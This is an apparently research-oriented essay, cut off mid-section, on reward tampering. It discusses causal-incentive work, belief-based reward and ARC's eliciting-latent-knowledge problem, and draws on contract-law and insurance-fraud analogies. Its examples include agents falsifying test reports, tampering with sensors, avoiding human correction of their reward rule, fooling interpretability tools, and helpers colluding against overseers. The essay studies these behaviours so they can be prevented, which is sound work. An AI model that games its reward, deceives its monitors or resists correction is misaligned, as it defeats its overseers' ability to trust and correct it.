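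Without such a chain, the agent has no incentive. A chain doesn't guarantee an incentive, because an arrow shows only a possible influence, which may be zero in a particular case. Everitt and colleagues therefore use the diagrams to rule incentives out, and say only that an agent "may" have one where a chain exists. They add that if every chain from a variable to the reward passes through the agent's later decisions, the agent can gain by influencing that variable only if doing so makes it more informative.

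The running example is a grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around, and the designer wants diamonds in a goal area. In one version, the agent and the reward function share a camera that covers four nearby squares, and the reward depends on how many diamonds appear in the latest picture of the goal area. Stepping on a special square adds a fake diamond to the picture, which stays there as the agent moves, like a photograph taped to the lens. Trying to add a fifth fake removes them all. The agent earns the most by filling the whole view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

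The diagram for this grid contains two chains from action to reward:

- action → positions of the real diamonds → camera picture → reward
- action → fakes on the lens → camera picture → reward

A standard reinforcement-learning agent does whatever yields the most reward, so it may tamper with the camera. It has some reason not to, because it also needs clear pictures from the same camera to find its way. A coding agent usually has no such reason, because it can inspect its files directly while the scorer reads only the test report. It can therefore falsify the report without losing any information about the program.

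### Rewarding histories and beliefs

One remedy is to give the reward function the agent's whole history of actions and observations. This history can expose a fake diamond that looks real in a picture, because it includes the agent's move onto the square that produces fakes. Everitt and colleagues argue that a history-based reward function can avoid the tampering problem whenever some fixed policy reliably completes the task. The designer can reward the agent only while its actions match that policy. In the camera grid, the function would reward one step up, one step to the right and then stopping.

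A designer who could write this function would hardly need a learning agent, since programming the moves directly would be easier. The argument shows that a history can contain enough information to make tampering unprofitable, but not how to use that information. A practical reward function would have to reward success achieved in ways the designer never thought of, while giving no reward for faked success. The model also assumes the history is accurate, but a coding agent may be able to edit the log of its own commands.

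Belief-based reward, which Everitt and colleagues take from Hibbard, instead uses a summary of the history. An agent that plans ahead needs a predictive model, which condenses what matters from the past into a belief state, such as a probability for each possible arrangement of the grid. The reward function takes this belief state as input. In the camera grid, the first pictures are genuine and the agent can always clear the lens later. Tracking the real diamonds while fakes cover the view therefore helps the model predict future pictures, because the real ones may reappear. A reward function that reads those beliefs correctly gives no reward for a fake.

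The agent might then change the model that forms its beliefs. Suppose the belief state (0.9, 0.1) means 90% confidence that a diamond is in the goal area. If a changed model represented the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9), the unchanged reward function would encourage the opposite behaviour. An agent that considers how a new model would change its later decisions may therefore try to keep the current one, which could mean resisting further training. If the agent instead plans as if its current model will make all its later decisions, it has no reason to change the model or to preserve it. Everitt and colleagues derive this second result by assuming that the reward function stays fixed and that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

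Belief-based reward solves the problem of input tampering only if two further conditions hold. The observations must sometimes reveal whether the task is going well, because a belief state can't contain information that the history lacks. The reward function must also interpret the beliefs correctly, or the agent can earn reward by getting into belief states that the function interprets incorrectly.

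### Protecting the rule

Belief-based reward does not stop an agent from changing the rule that turns beliefs into reward. Everitt and colleagues study this rule tampering in another version of the grid. One number sets the reward for each diamond in the goal area, and another sets the reward for each rock. Each number is either +1 or −1, and the agent can flip it by standing on its square. At the start, rocks wrongly earn +1 and diamonds −1, but the user corrects the numbers if the agent passes by. The agent's behaviour depends on how it judges its plans.

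| How the agent judges plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| By the rewards it will receive | Sets both numbers to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| By the current rule, allowing for how a new rule would change its later behaviour | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| By the current rule, ignoring that effect | Lets the user correct the rule and collects diamonds |
| By the rule that the user's feedback would have produced under a safe policy | Collects diamonds |

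The idea of judging plans by the current rule comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that rewrite themselves. It removes the direct gain from changing the rule, because the agent doesn't count the higher rewards that a changed rule would give. An agent that foresees its own later behaviour still has a reason to protect the rule, even a mistaken one, so it avoids the user, who might correct it. If the agent instead plans without considering how a new rule would change its later behaviour, it is indifferent to correction. This requires that the rule affect the world only through the agent's actions and that rewards depend only on the state of the world. For instance, if other systems could read the rule, an agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate.

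The safe-policy approach takes correction into account from the start. The designer specifies a policy that influences the user as little as possible, such as walking to the user and waiting. The agent estimates what rule the user's feedback would have produced under that policy, and maximises reward under that rule. The agent's actions can't change the rule, but it can still gain by learning the rule sooner, perhaps by pressing the user for information. It may also ignore a genuine correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy. In *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*, Armstrong (2020) showed that this framework corresponds closely to a separate line of work on "uninfluenceable" learning, in which the agent's actions can't steer which reward function it infers.

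These remedies assume that the designer can specify how the agent evaluates its plans. Developers of current coding agents mostly reinforce the behaviour of a neural network and cannot specify this directly, and Everitt and colleagues leave practical, scalable algorithms to future work. The remedies also do not correct a badly chosen goal. If the CoastRunners boat were rewarded for points, it would keep circling the lagoon even under a perfectly protected reward rule.

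### Reading the outcome from the agent's beliefs

Suppose a designer manages to reward a coding agent according to its beliefs about the program. Let e be the probability that the reader, the component that interprets those beliefs, misreads "the program is broken" as "the program works". Falsifying a report leaves the program broken and yields an average reward of e − 0.1. Honest work fails 40% of the time and then benefits from the same errors, so it yields 0.30 + 0.4e. Honest work is therefore the better choice as long as e is below two thirds, and a mediocre reader is good enough if its errors don't depend on how the program came to be broken. If the reader makes these errors only when the agent has falsified something, the limit drops to 0.40, the same as for a scorer that accepts false reports, and the agent's beliefs need protection just as other records do.

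Training can drive the reader towards such targeted mistakes. *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective* (Ward, Everitt and colleagues, 2023) considers a person who bases feedback on an interpretability tool, which translates a network's internal activity into something people can understand. The activity influences the tool's output, which influences the feedback, and this chain in the diagram allows an incentive to fool the tool. This is consistent with the 2021 result about agents that have no reason to change their predictive models, because that result concerns how an agent plans, whereas feedback during training also changes the network itself. Training can therefore favour internal states that make the tool's output look good, even if the agent never plans to deceive anyone.

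In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider whether a reliable reader can be trained at all. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras, sensors and machinery. One part of the system, a predictor, takes the camera images so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the cameras will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out a plan whose video looks good to them. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or put a picture in front of a camera.

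To predict the video that results from such a plan, the predictor must somehow represent what happens to the diamond and the camera. So the predictor contains the information people need, even though the video doesn't show it. Extracting this information is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

The natural approach is to train a reporter, an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can't label cases where the tampering is too subtle for them to notice. So the trainer uses easier cases, including some where a weak AI tampers with the sensors in an obvious way, and hopes the reporter will also answer correctly in the hard cases.

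Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator converts the predictor's representation of the world into human terms. For example, if the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's location and checks whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe. The two give the same answers in every case that people can judge correctly.

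| Case | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Theft in full view of the camera | No | No | No |
| Obvious tampering with the camera | No | No | No |
| Tampering that no viewer could detect | No | No | Yes |

The training data contain only the kinds of cases in the first three rows, so training on them would not favour the translator over the simulator. Labelling mistakes would favour the simulator. If people mislabelled 10 of 1,000 examples because the video misled them, a perfect simulator would reproduce all 1,000 labels, while a perfect translator would be penalised for 10 correct answers. If the simulator were then used as part of the reward, the system would once again gain by producing a convincing video. The same ambiguity affects the agent itself, because if the record and the outcome always agree in its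 data, rewarding one looks the same as rewarding the other.

### Attempts to favour the honest reporter

Christiano and colleagues look for a training method that would work however the predictor represents the world, and they reject any method for which they can imagine a clear failure. Adding cameras that watch one another might help in practice, but it offers no guarantee against a system that can find plans too sophisticated for people to understand.

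A better source of labels is a person who secretly tampers with the vault and then reports what really happened. Suppose people could discover a hundred weaknesses in the camera software. The person tampering exploits one of them, while someone watching the video checks for three others and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this viewer gets the answer wrong, and training penalises it. But training could still produce a reporter that imitates a much more thorough viewer, one who would check for all hundred. That reporter would do well on all these examples and still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands.

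AI assistants might help people label more cases by teaching them the missing physics. But training a network to predict well may uncover facts about the world with less computation than any process that also explains them to people. With the same amount of computation, the predictor could still use facts that its human judges and their assistants have not discovered.

Instead of improving the labels, the trainer could penalise some property that only the simulator has. A preference for simple reporters would favour honesty only as long as the translator is simpler than the simulator. The simulator has to contain a complete model of human reasoning, and the translator needs only the connections between the predictor's concepts and human ones. But those connections can become more complicated as the predictor grows, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size, so the simulator could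 be the simpler of the two if the predictor is large enough.

A limit on computing time looks more promising, because the translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed. It helps only if the training cases are hard enough that imitating human reasoning takes a lot of computation, and Christiano and colleagues leave open whether anyone could construct such cases. They also suggest comparing answers across similar cases. If two break-ins are nearly identical but the tampering is visible in only one, a simulator would report tampering only there. A trainer could penalise the inconsistency, although a reporter might then learn to give false answers that are consistent.

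These objections concern guarantees and do not show that ordinary training would usually produce a simulator. Christiano and colleagues think training could plausibly produce a translator, since the predictor has already inferred what happened and translating may be the most natural way to answer. Finding out how often this happens in practice requires experiments, such as those using the measurement-tampering benchmark that Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues built. In 2021 Christiano gave the problem a 50% chance of having a solution that works in the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

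Christiano and colleagues describe two reasons why other researchers are less worried. Some expect honest reporting to be easy even for very capable systems. Others expect developers to rely for a while on weaker systems, whose work people can check in small pieces, and to use those systems to solve the problem for stronger ones. This plan depends on the checks remaining reliable in the meantime. Ward and colleagues examine a version in which an AI helper advises the person who gives feedback. The agent may still gain by deceiving the person, and may also gain by deceiving the helper. The helper and the agent might also cooperate against the person.

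Researchers outside ARC have also worked on the problem. EleutherAI's project page, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, notes that the most common way to find out what a model has learned is still to ask it in some form, and that there is no sure way to recover what it believes. In May 2025, Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* discussed low-probability estimation, which involves estimating how likely a model is to do something too rare to appear in ordinary tests.

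A reward designer may not need a reporter that can answer every question. Christiano and colleagues focus on "narrow elicitation", which covers only questions that people already understand and that have clear answers. If someone replaces a chair with an identical one between 7:05 and 7:06, the reporter must not answer that the chair looks the same because nothing happened to it, but it doesn't have to settle what makes a chair the same chair. The comparable question about a coding agent is whether a passing test report came from running the tests or from something else the agent did to produce the same text. People could agree on the answer even if they disagreed about what counts as good software.

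## Third view: a falsified record does not count, as in contract law

Some farmers in southeastern Colorado held federal crop insurance that pays out when less rain falls than usual. In 2016 and 2017, they covered and damaged rain gauges to make an ordinary season look like a drought. Two of them pleaded guilty and received prison terms of two and six months (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Colorado, *Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison*, 2024). They also had to pay $3.1 million in restitution and agreed to pay another $3.5 million to settle civil claims, without admitting liability beyond their pleas.

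Neither farmer went to trial to argue that the policy required only a low reading. Supporters of the third view would treat a learning system's reward the same way, so that a record the agent falsified earns nothing. This is genuine-record reward, and contract lawyers have worked on its difficulties for well over a century.

### Three readings of a rainfall policy

The Colorado Sun described how the insurance works. The government divides the region into squares 17 miles across, each with at least four monitored weather stations. A farmer picks a threshold, such as 80% of the long-term average rainfall, and two months that matter for the crop. If the measured rainfall in the square is below the threshold, the policy pays, even if the farmer's grass grew fairly well.

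"Pay if rainfall is low" could refer to what the gauges show, to what fell on the farmer's own land, or to what the gauges show when nobody has interfered with them. The three interpretations give different results.

| What happened | What the gauges show | What fell on the farm | What undisturbed gauges show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drought everywhere | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| Rain on the farm but not at the gauges | Pay | Don't pay | Pay |
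| Rain at the gauges but not on the farm | Don't pay | Pay | Don't pay |
| Farmer covers the gauges in a wet spring | Pay | Don't pay | Don't pay |
| Farmer covers the gauges in a drought | Pay | Pay | Pay |

Payment based on an undisturbed gauge is the only reading of the contract that both sides would have accepted at its price. They plainly did not agree to insure the rain on the farm. They chose an index so that nobody would have to inspect the land, and a farmer whose fields stay dry while a storm soaks the gauges has no claim. They are just as unlikely to have agreed to pay on whatever the gauges show. The premium for $2,000 of potential payout is about $200, half of it paid by the government, which makes sense if the policy pays out roughly one year in ten. If the buyer could trigger the payout by covering the gauge with a cake pan, the insurer would have to charge the full $2,000.

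The third view can be applied in two ways, as the last row of the table shows. A farmer who covers the gauges during a real drought has falsified the record, but undisturbed gauges would have shown low rainfall too. The insurer could replace the false record with the one that honest measurement would have produced and pay the farmer, or it could give the false record no effect and pay nothing. The formula f(M) × G follows the second, stricter rule, because G is 0 whenever the record did not arise through the authorised process.

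For rainfall, the replacement record can only be an estimate, since the storm has passed. A trainer of coding agents can often recover the report that an undisturbed test run would have given by rerunning the tests on a clean copy of the agent's files. The trainer then doesn't need to find out whether anyone tampered with the original. This doesn't work for records that no one can generate again, such as a log of what the agent did during a task or a customer's reaction to its work.

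### When an honest mistake binds

Contract law lets some records stand even though they are wrong. In 1870 a contractor named Kihlberg agreed to haul government supplies from the Kansas Pacific Railway to army posts across the Southwest. The government paid by weight and distance, and the contract left the army's chief quartermaster for the district of New Mexico to determine the distances. His figures were shorter than the usual wagon route and even shorter than a straight line between the places, so they were certainly wrong as measurements of any road.

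The U.S. Supreme Court held Kihlberg to the officer's distances in *Kihlberg v. United States* (1878). The parties had given the officer the power to fix the distances as well as to measure them. Nobody had alleged fraud, and the court thought the errors too small to suggest dishonesty. It added that without an agreed way of settling distances, the parties might have faced constant and ruinous litigation. The officer's decision therefore bound both parties unless there was fraud, a mistake so gross that it implied bad faith, or a failure to exercise honest judgement.

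The rule also applies to a refusal to certify. In *Sweeney v. United States*, the builder of a wall would be paid only after a government inspector certified the work. An army officer inspected the wall and refused to certify it because the materials and workmanship were below the standard in the contract. The lower court found the refusal honest, and the Supreme Court affirmed the judgment, relying on *Kihlberg*.

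Genuine-record reward likewise lets a verdict stand when the test was too weak or too strict. Like the parties in *Kihlberg*, a trainer has reason to accept such verdicts, because reopening every verdict would be a greater burden than most of the errors are.

The exceptions to finality have grown more detailed since then. In *Hickman & Co v Roberts* (1913), an architect, under pressure from the client, withheld a certificate that would have entitled the builders to payment. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, allowed the builders to recover without it. The exception therefore covers a corrupted scorer as well as a forged record, which makes it the nearest legal equivalent of a ban on rule tampering.

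A scorer can also lose its authority without being corrupt. In *Panamena Europea Navigacion v Frederick Leyland and Co* (1947), a surveyor refused to consider issuing a certificate until the contractors supplied information that the contract did not entitle him to. The client took his side, but the House of Lords held that the contractors no longer needed the certificate. The surveyor had misread his task, and a decision is final only if it answers the question that the parties asked. Some of the tests in *The Verification Horizon*, such as those that required a typing error, failed this standard.

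Many modern commercial contracts make an expert's figure final "save for fraud or manifest error". In *Veba Oil v Petrotrade* (2001), the English Court of Appeal defined a manifest error as a blunder so obvious that it leaves no room for a difference of opinion. A figure that makes a road shorter than the straight line between its ends might well qualify, so Kihlberg could have done better under such a clause. The same court held that a fuel inspector's result did not bind the parties, whether or not it was accurate, because the inspector had used a different test method from the one in the contract.

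Even when a certificate is final between the parties, the certifier can be liable for carelessness. The architects in *Sutcliffe v. Thackrah and others* (1974) argued that they owed their client honesty, but not care, when certifying a builder's work. The House of Lords disagreed, so a client who overpays because of a careless certificate can sue the architect. Similarly, when a scorer makes an honest error in training, the natural response is to fix the scorer and leave the agent alone.

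### Conditions brought about in bad faith

Rules about the parties' own conduct fit a rain gauge better than rules about corrupt architects, because a gauge has no judgement to corrupt. Section 162 of the German Civil Code, in *Title 4. Conditions and specification of time*, is one such rule. If the party who stands to gain from a condition brings it about in bad faith, the law treats the condition as unsatisfied. The UNIDROIT Principles, a model set of rules for international commercial contracts, instead prevent a party who brings a condition about contrary to good faith from relying on it, as Unilex's *Selected Cases by Article & Issues* sets out.

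Both rules depend on what the party caused. A farmer who covers a gauge in a wet spring caused the low reading, but one who covers it in a drought can argue that the policy would have paid anyway. If that argument is accepted, the bad-faith rules lead to the same result as an undisturbed gauge would.

The same provisions also cover the opposite case. Under section 162, and under article 156 of the Swiss Code of Obligations as Lawbrary reproduces it in *Federal Act on the Amendment of the Swiss Civil Code*, a condition counts as fulfilled if a party prevented it in bad faith. American lawyers call this the prevention doctrine. Section 245 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, excuses a condition if a party's own breach contributed materially to its failure, even without bad faith. A homeowner who has promised to pay a painter after an inspection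 can't avoid paying by locking out the inspector.

Kihlberg's contract contained its own prevention rule. If the contractor asked in writing, the army had to convene a board of survey to examine each delivery for losses. If the army failed to do so, the contract treated the goods as delivered in full and in good condition, so the army, which controlled the measurement, bore any loss that went unmeasured.

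This part of the law transfers badly to training. In Millidge's account of the Hugging Face break-in, the files the agents needed for their task were missing, so the developer had in effect prevented them from succeeding. Treating the condition as fulfilled would give full reward for work that nobody did, and training would reinforce whatever the agents happened to be doing. A painter who has spent time and money deserves protection, but an agent in training has no comparable claim. The trainer mainly needs the reward to be informative, so it makes more sense to discard the episode.

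### Cancelling a payment and punishing a fraud

Whether the insurance program owed the Colorado farmers anything depends on what the policy means, which is a separate question from how to penalize people who fake a drought. The Colorado Sun puts the payouts from the spring of 2017 at about $3 million, so the $3.1 million in restitution roughly repaid them. The civil settlement and the prison terms were additional penalties. In the audit arithmetic, the settlement alone was a fine slightly larger than the reward.

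A fine of that size deters people only if investigators catch a substantial share of the cheating. A former farmhand told the government that the tampering had been going on since at least 2010, and prosecutors who looked into other years were constrained by the statute of limitations.

The two questions can have different answers even when someone clearly lied. In *Versloot Dredging v HDI Gerling* (2016), a ship's managers gave the insurers an untrue account of an alarm, although the claim for flood damage was valid without it. The UK Supreme Court held that the insurers still had to pay. The equivalent in the coding example is a working program with a falsified test report, for which outcome-based and genuine-record reward give different results.

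A trainer has a reason to be stricter than the court was, because in training the reward would reinforce the forgery along with the honest work. The system may next forge a report for a program that doesn't work. Paying a valid claim does not teach a shipowner's staff to lie, or at least the court could leave that risk to other rules.

Separating the questions also allows different standards of proof. Courts require stronger evidence to imprison someone than to order them to return money. A trainer could likewise withhold reward on reasonable suspicion but impose a penalty only on firm evidence, which would limit the harm to honest agents that look guilty. However, withholding reward is less effective than imposing a penalty, as Li and colleagues found in their training runs.

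### When the record is an opinion

Whether someone covered a gauge is a physical fact, but many records are judgements, and it is harder to say what makes a judgement false. A well-documented example is the London Inter-bank Offered Rate, or LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate that once determined payments on contracts worth more than $300 trillion. For the US dollar rate, staff at 16 banks each submitted an estimate every business day of the rate at which their bank could borrow. The administrator's agent discarded the four highest and four lowest figures and published the average of the other eight.

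The UK Supreme Court's judgment in *R v Hayes; R v Palombo* (2025) recounts an episode from an American case. In November 2005, a Deutsche Bank supervisor in New York asked for a higher rate because the bank's traders were due to receive interest on about $15 billion. The employee who made the submission had planned to enter 4.29% but entered 4.295%. The other seven figures in the average were all 4.29%, so the published rate rose from 4.29% to 4.29063%. On $15 billion, the difference is worth about $7,800 for one month.

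Discarding the extremes gave only partial protection. An inflated figure among the top four is left out of the average, but it can push another bank's high figure down into the middle group, which is averaged. Two banks working together could move the rate further. The submissions were separate measurements in the sense of the corrupted-reward theorem only if the people making them did not cooperate.

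The figure of 4.295% was not clearly false. Banks could borrow at slightly different rates from different lenders at the same moment, and on quiet days there might be no offers, so the submitter had to form an opinion. Tom Hayes, a trader convicted in 2015 and sentenced to 14 years in prison, later reduced to 11, admitted asking submitters to choose figures that favoured his trading, but denied asking for any figure outside the range they could honestly have given. The trial judge told the jury that a submission influenced by trading advantage could not, as a matter of law, be genuine.

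In July 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that this direction was wrong. A submission was false only if it did not express the submitter's actual opinion, which was a question of fact for the jury. The jury could have treated the trading motive as evidence that the opinion was insincere, but the law did not require it to. The court quashed the convictions of Hayes and of Carlo Palombo, who had faced similar charges over the equivalent euro rate, but noted that there was ample evidence on which a properly directed jury could have convicted them. The Serious Fraud Office (2025) decided against a retrial and later concluded that the same reasoning could apply to five other people.

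For a record of this kind, G depends on a state of mind. Suppose a trainer bases part of a coding agent's reward on the agent's own estimate of how likely its program is to work, and the agent always picks the top of the range that the evidence supports. To decide whether the estimate is genuine in the court's sense, the trainer would have to know what the agent believes, which is again the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The trainer can avoid this problem with a procedural rule that the estimate must come from a separate system that receives no reward for a high figure. The trainer can check whether the rule was followed without knowing what any system believed.

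### Real events, staged for the payment

Someone can also arrange an event in order to collect on it, and the record of that event can still be accurate and properly made. Credit default swaps are contracts that pay the buyer if a named borrower fails to pay its debts. In 2018 Hovnanian, an American homebuilder, skipped an interest payment on bonds held by its own subsidiary, although it had the money to pay. It did so under an agreement with GSO Capital Partners, an investment firm that had bought swaps on Hovnanian's debt and was offering the company cheap financing. Solus, a hedge fund that had sold swaps on that debt, sued, and the parties settled before any court had decided whether the swaps should pay.

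Hovnanian really did miss the payment, and an honest observer with full access to the accounts would have reported that. The exception for fraudulent certificates therefore doesn't help, and neither does asking what an undisturbed gauge would show. A rule against bringing about conditions in bad faith might help, but a court would first have to decide whether a financing deal between two willing companies was bad faith or just hard bargaining.

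The International Swaps and Derivatives Association, the trade body that publishes the standard terms for swaps, instead issued an amendment to the contract in 2019. Where the parties adopt it, a missed payment counts as a default only if it results from or leads to a deterioration in the borrower's creditworthiness or financial condition. This ties the swap's payout more closely to what sellers had meant to insure.

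In reward terms, the staged default is gaming, like the CoastRunners boat's score. Under the third view, a designer who picked the wrong record has the same remedy as the swap market, which is to redraft the terms. Redrafting only addresses schemes that are already known, and each new term, such as "deterioration", can itself be disputed.

### Falsification by a stranger

The Colorado investigators had to be careful about other policyholders, because anyone insured in the same 17-mile square may have received a payout for the drought without knowing it was fake. The German and UNIDROIT rules apply only if the party who benefits acted in bad faith, so they do not cover an innocent neighbour. On the undisturbed-gauge reading, however, the neighbour was never owed the money, no matter who covered the gauge.

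A dispute on the prediction market Polymarket raised the same problem in November 2025. Users had bet on whether Russian forces would capture a road junction in the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad by the end of 15 November. Under the terms, the answer was yes if any part of the junction was shaded red on the map published by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research organisation. The terms excluded temporary glitches and errors in the map.

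Shortly before the market closed, someone at ISW edited the map to show a Russian advance that had not happened. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reports that Polymarket paid the winners and that the edit was gone by the next morning. In its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025), ISW called the edit unauthorised and said it was not part of its assessment for that or any other day. ISW then removed a researcher's name from its website, and a source told Responsible Statecraft the researcher had been fired.

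Those who had bet on "no" had the better case, though those who had bet on "yes" could argue that the terms required only red shading, which was there, and that the exclusion was meant for technical faults. The terms relied on ISW's map because it expresses ISW's judgement, and a change that ISW disowned within hours is an error by any ordinary standard. This conclusion does not depend on who made the edit or why. If the editor had no stake in the market, the rules on bad faith would not apply to the winners, but the market would still have paid on a false record.

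Even the time of the edit is unclear. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* places the false advance on the map before 10:48 UTC (5:48 a.m. Eastern) on 15 November. ISW dates the edit to the night of 15 to 16 November, Eastern time. The deadline was 11:59 p.m. on the 15th, so a judge would need a reliable log of edits just to establish whether the shading appeared in time.

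ISW now marks the map as provisional while its staff are editing and as final once they finish. A contract that referred only to the final version would be harder to trigger with a stray edit. But ISW never agreed to let anyone settle bets with its maps, and it objects to the practice. Reward designers often borrow records too, such as tests that programmers wrote for another purpose. The people who maintain these records have no particular reason to protect them against the agent.

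When several agents share an environment, one can earn reward from a file that another has falsified. A workable rule is for the trainer to correct the reward of every agent that benefited, so that the signal is accurate, but penalize only the agent that falsified the file.

### Rewards as incomplete contracts

The insurance policy probably needed no clause about cake pans, because any court would have supplied one. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that reward functions lack this way of filling in missing terms. Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Hadfield, a legal scholar, start from the economist's ideal of a complete contingent contract, which specifies what the agent receives for every action in every state of the world. Such a contract would align the agent's interests perfectly with those of the person who hired it. Nobody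 can write one, and they think nobody can write a complete reward function either, for largely the same reasons.

Contracts are incomplete partly because people can't foresee every situation, and working out terms for the ones they do foresee takes time and money. A reason more relevant to falsified records is that a contract can't usefully depend on a fact that no court could verify, even if both parties know it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare this to rewards that engineers do not know how to implement. Outcome-based and genuine-record rewards both face this problem.

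Parties also leave gaps on purpose. They may expect to renegotiate once they know more, or prefer to have a court fill the gap later, with better information than they had when they signed. A trainer who promises to void falsified records without listing every kind of falsification does the same thing, and relies on somebody to decide when a case comes up.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should aim to design well despite them. Contracts between people work despite their gaps because law and custom supply the missing terms. Their example is an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The wording makes no exceptions, but the parties didn't intend the seller to deliver if a hurricane destroys the crop, or the buyer to pay if the peas arrive rotten. They propose research into AI systems that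 can fill the gaps in an instruction in the same way, by using the norms around it.

They also anticipate the objection that an AI system, unlike a human agent, has only the goal its designer gives it and so seems to have no reason to exploit a gap. They reply that the system's goal comes from the reward as written. When that reward differs from what the designer wanted, the system and the designer are in effect playing against each other, which can happen even with quite ordinary systems. They reserve the term "strongly strategic" for systems that can rewrite their own rewards or manipulate people.

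The argument is more convincing for falsification than for gaming. Almost anyone who hires a builder, human or artificial, would agree that a forged inspection report earns no payment, so the implied term is easy to state. Custom is much less clear about a boat that collects points without finishing a race, or a program that passes every agreed test but is hard to maintain. Courts often refuse to rescue a party from a bad bargain, and the swap market had to write its own amendment.

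### From the courtroom to the training run

An implied term changes what people do only because institutions enforce it, and they must discover violations to do so. In Colorado, weather service staff noticed storm clouds passing over gauges that recorded no rain, and repair crews kept finding cut wires and covered funnels. The local director told The Colorado Sun that even then it did not occur to the staff that people were responsible. They worked out the explanation when insurance investigators, who had seen other warning signs, contacted the weather service. Prosecutors charged the two farmers in 2023, six years after the last tampering in the case.

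When money depends on a record, other people watch it too. In April 2026, temperature readings at Charles de Gaulle airport in Paris jumped on two evenings when traders had bet heavily on the day's high. On the second evening the reading rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes. According to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*, the people who reported the anomaly included traders and a meteorologist whose company certifies weather insurance that depends on the station. Météo-France, the national weather agency, inspected the instrument and filed a complaint for tampering. An investigation opened on 4 May, according to CommentCaMarche's *C'est terminé pour Polymarket* (2026).

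A training run has few such observers. Everyone who bets against a false reading loses money and so has a reason to complain, but a false test report harms nobody until someone uses the program. In the meantime it looks like progress, and the trainer, who is the only injured party, is the one most pleased by the rising score.

Somebody also has to decide doubtful cases, preferably someone other than the scorer whose verdict is in question. Courts do this slowly, and Hayes waited almost ten years after his conviction for a final ruling on what "genuine" meant. A training run can produce many thousands of episodes in a day, so a human judge can see only a tiny fraction, and a model that judges the rest can also be fooled. *Kihlberg* suggests reducing the work by letting ordinary verdicts stand and reopening them only when there is evidence of tampering. Scoring errors that don't involve tampering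 then go uncorrected in individual cases, and the trainer deals with them by improving the tests.

Undoing a payment is harder in training than in law. The farmers could return $3.1 million, which left the insurance program roughly where it would have been. In training, a reward changes the network, and every later update builds on that change. If the trainer discovers a falsified report before the next update, removing it takes almost no work. Suppose instead that the trainer saves a copy of the network every 100 steps and discovers at step 1,000 that the agent began falsifying reports at step 430. To reverse the effect fully, the trainer must return to step 400 and repeat 600 steps of training. Penalizing the agent from step 1,000 onwards takes less computation and may suppress the behaviour, but it does not restore the network that honest rewards would have produced. A voiding rule is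 therefore much more useful when the checks run before each update than when they run at the end.

The law also relies on people to read terms by their purpose and foresee what a court will do. The Colorado farmers knew that covering a gauge was cheating. One of them drafted affidavits denying the conspiracy for potential witnesses to sign, which someone who had innocently misread the policy is unlikely to have done. A warning deters such people even if they have never been caught, because they can foresee a trial.

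Learning by trial and error involves no such foresight, so training reinforces an undetected forgery whatever the designer's rule was. A language model, however, has read a great deal about contracts, cheating and good faith before it receives any reward, and a developer can state the rule to it in words. If the model takes "pass the tests" to mean what a conscientious programmer would take it to mean, it already applies the implied term when choosing its actions, and the scorer has fewer forgeries to catch. Continued training on a scorer that accepts false reports would then push the model away from that reading, because every accepted forgery rewards the literal one.

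## Fourth view: make a false record worth less

An employer who can't tell genuine sales from invented ones can still pay a smaller commission. Salespeople then have less reason to invent sales, but also less reason to make real ones. Supporters of the fourth view accept this tradeoff because they expect some forgery to continue despite any audit or legal penalty. Economists have studied the tradeoff since the 1970s, and several training methods now make it in different ways.

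### Paying to check and paying to fake

Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979) studies two people who want to share a risk. One has an uncertain income that the other can't see. They agree in advance how much the first will pay the second, and in which cases the first must prove the income. Proof costs money but always reveals the truth. Where the contract requires no proof, the payment has to be a fixed sum, since the person with the income would otherwise claim whatever income led to the smallest payment.

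Townsend proves that the best contract of this kind requires proof of income only when income falls below a threshold. An ordinary loan works this way, because the borrower pays a fixed amount and has to show the lender the accounts only in bankruptcy. Townsend also shows that random checks can be better for both sides than a fixed rule. By the same logic, a trainer would audit reports of success and accept admissions of failure, since an agent rarely gains by pretending to have failed.

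In Townsend's model, a person can conceal income but can't fool the auditor. Lacker and Weinberg (1989), in *Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification*, removed the auditor. Both sides see a figure for the income, and the person who receives it can falsify the figure at a cost. The best contract that leaves no reason to falsify sets a flat payment for low incomes. Above that range, the payment rises by less than a dollar for each extra dollar of income. A gentler slope makes a misreported dollar worth less. The best contract overall may still allow some falsification, except at the highest incomes.

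Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom reached a related conclusion in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), using a model in which the worker doesn't falsify anything. The worker divides attention between two essential tasks, and the employer can measure only one. A bonus for the measured task draws attention away from the other. If the worker will put in some effort without a bonus, the best contract can be a fixed wage. They also point out that an employer can restrict what the worker may do instead of paying for results, an idea that reappears below in the training of language models.

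### Leniency towards bad news

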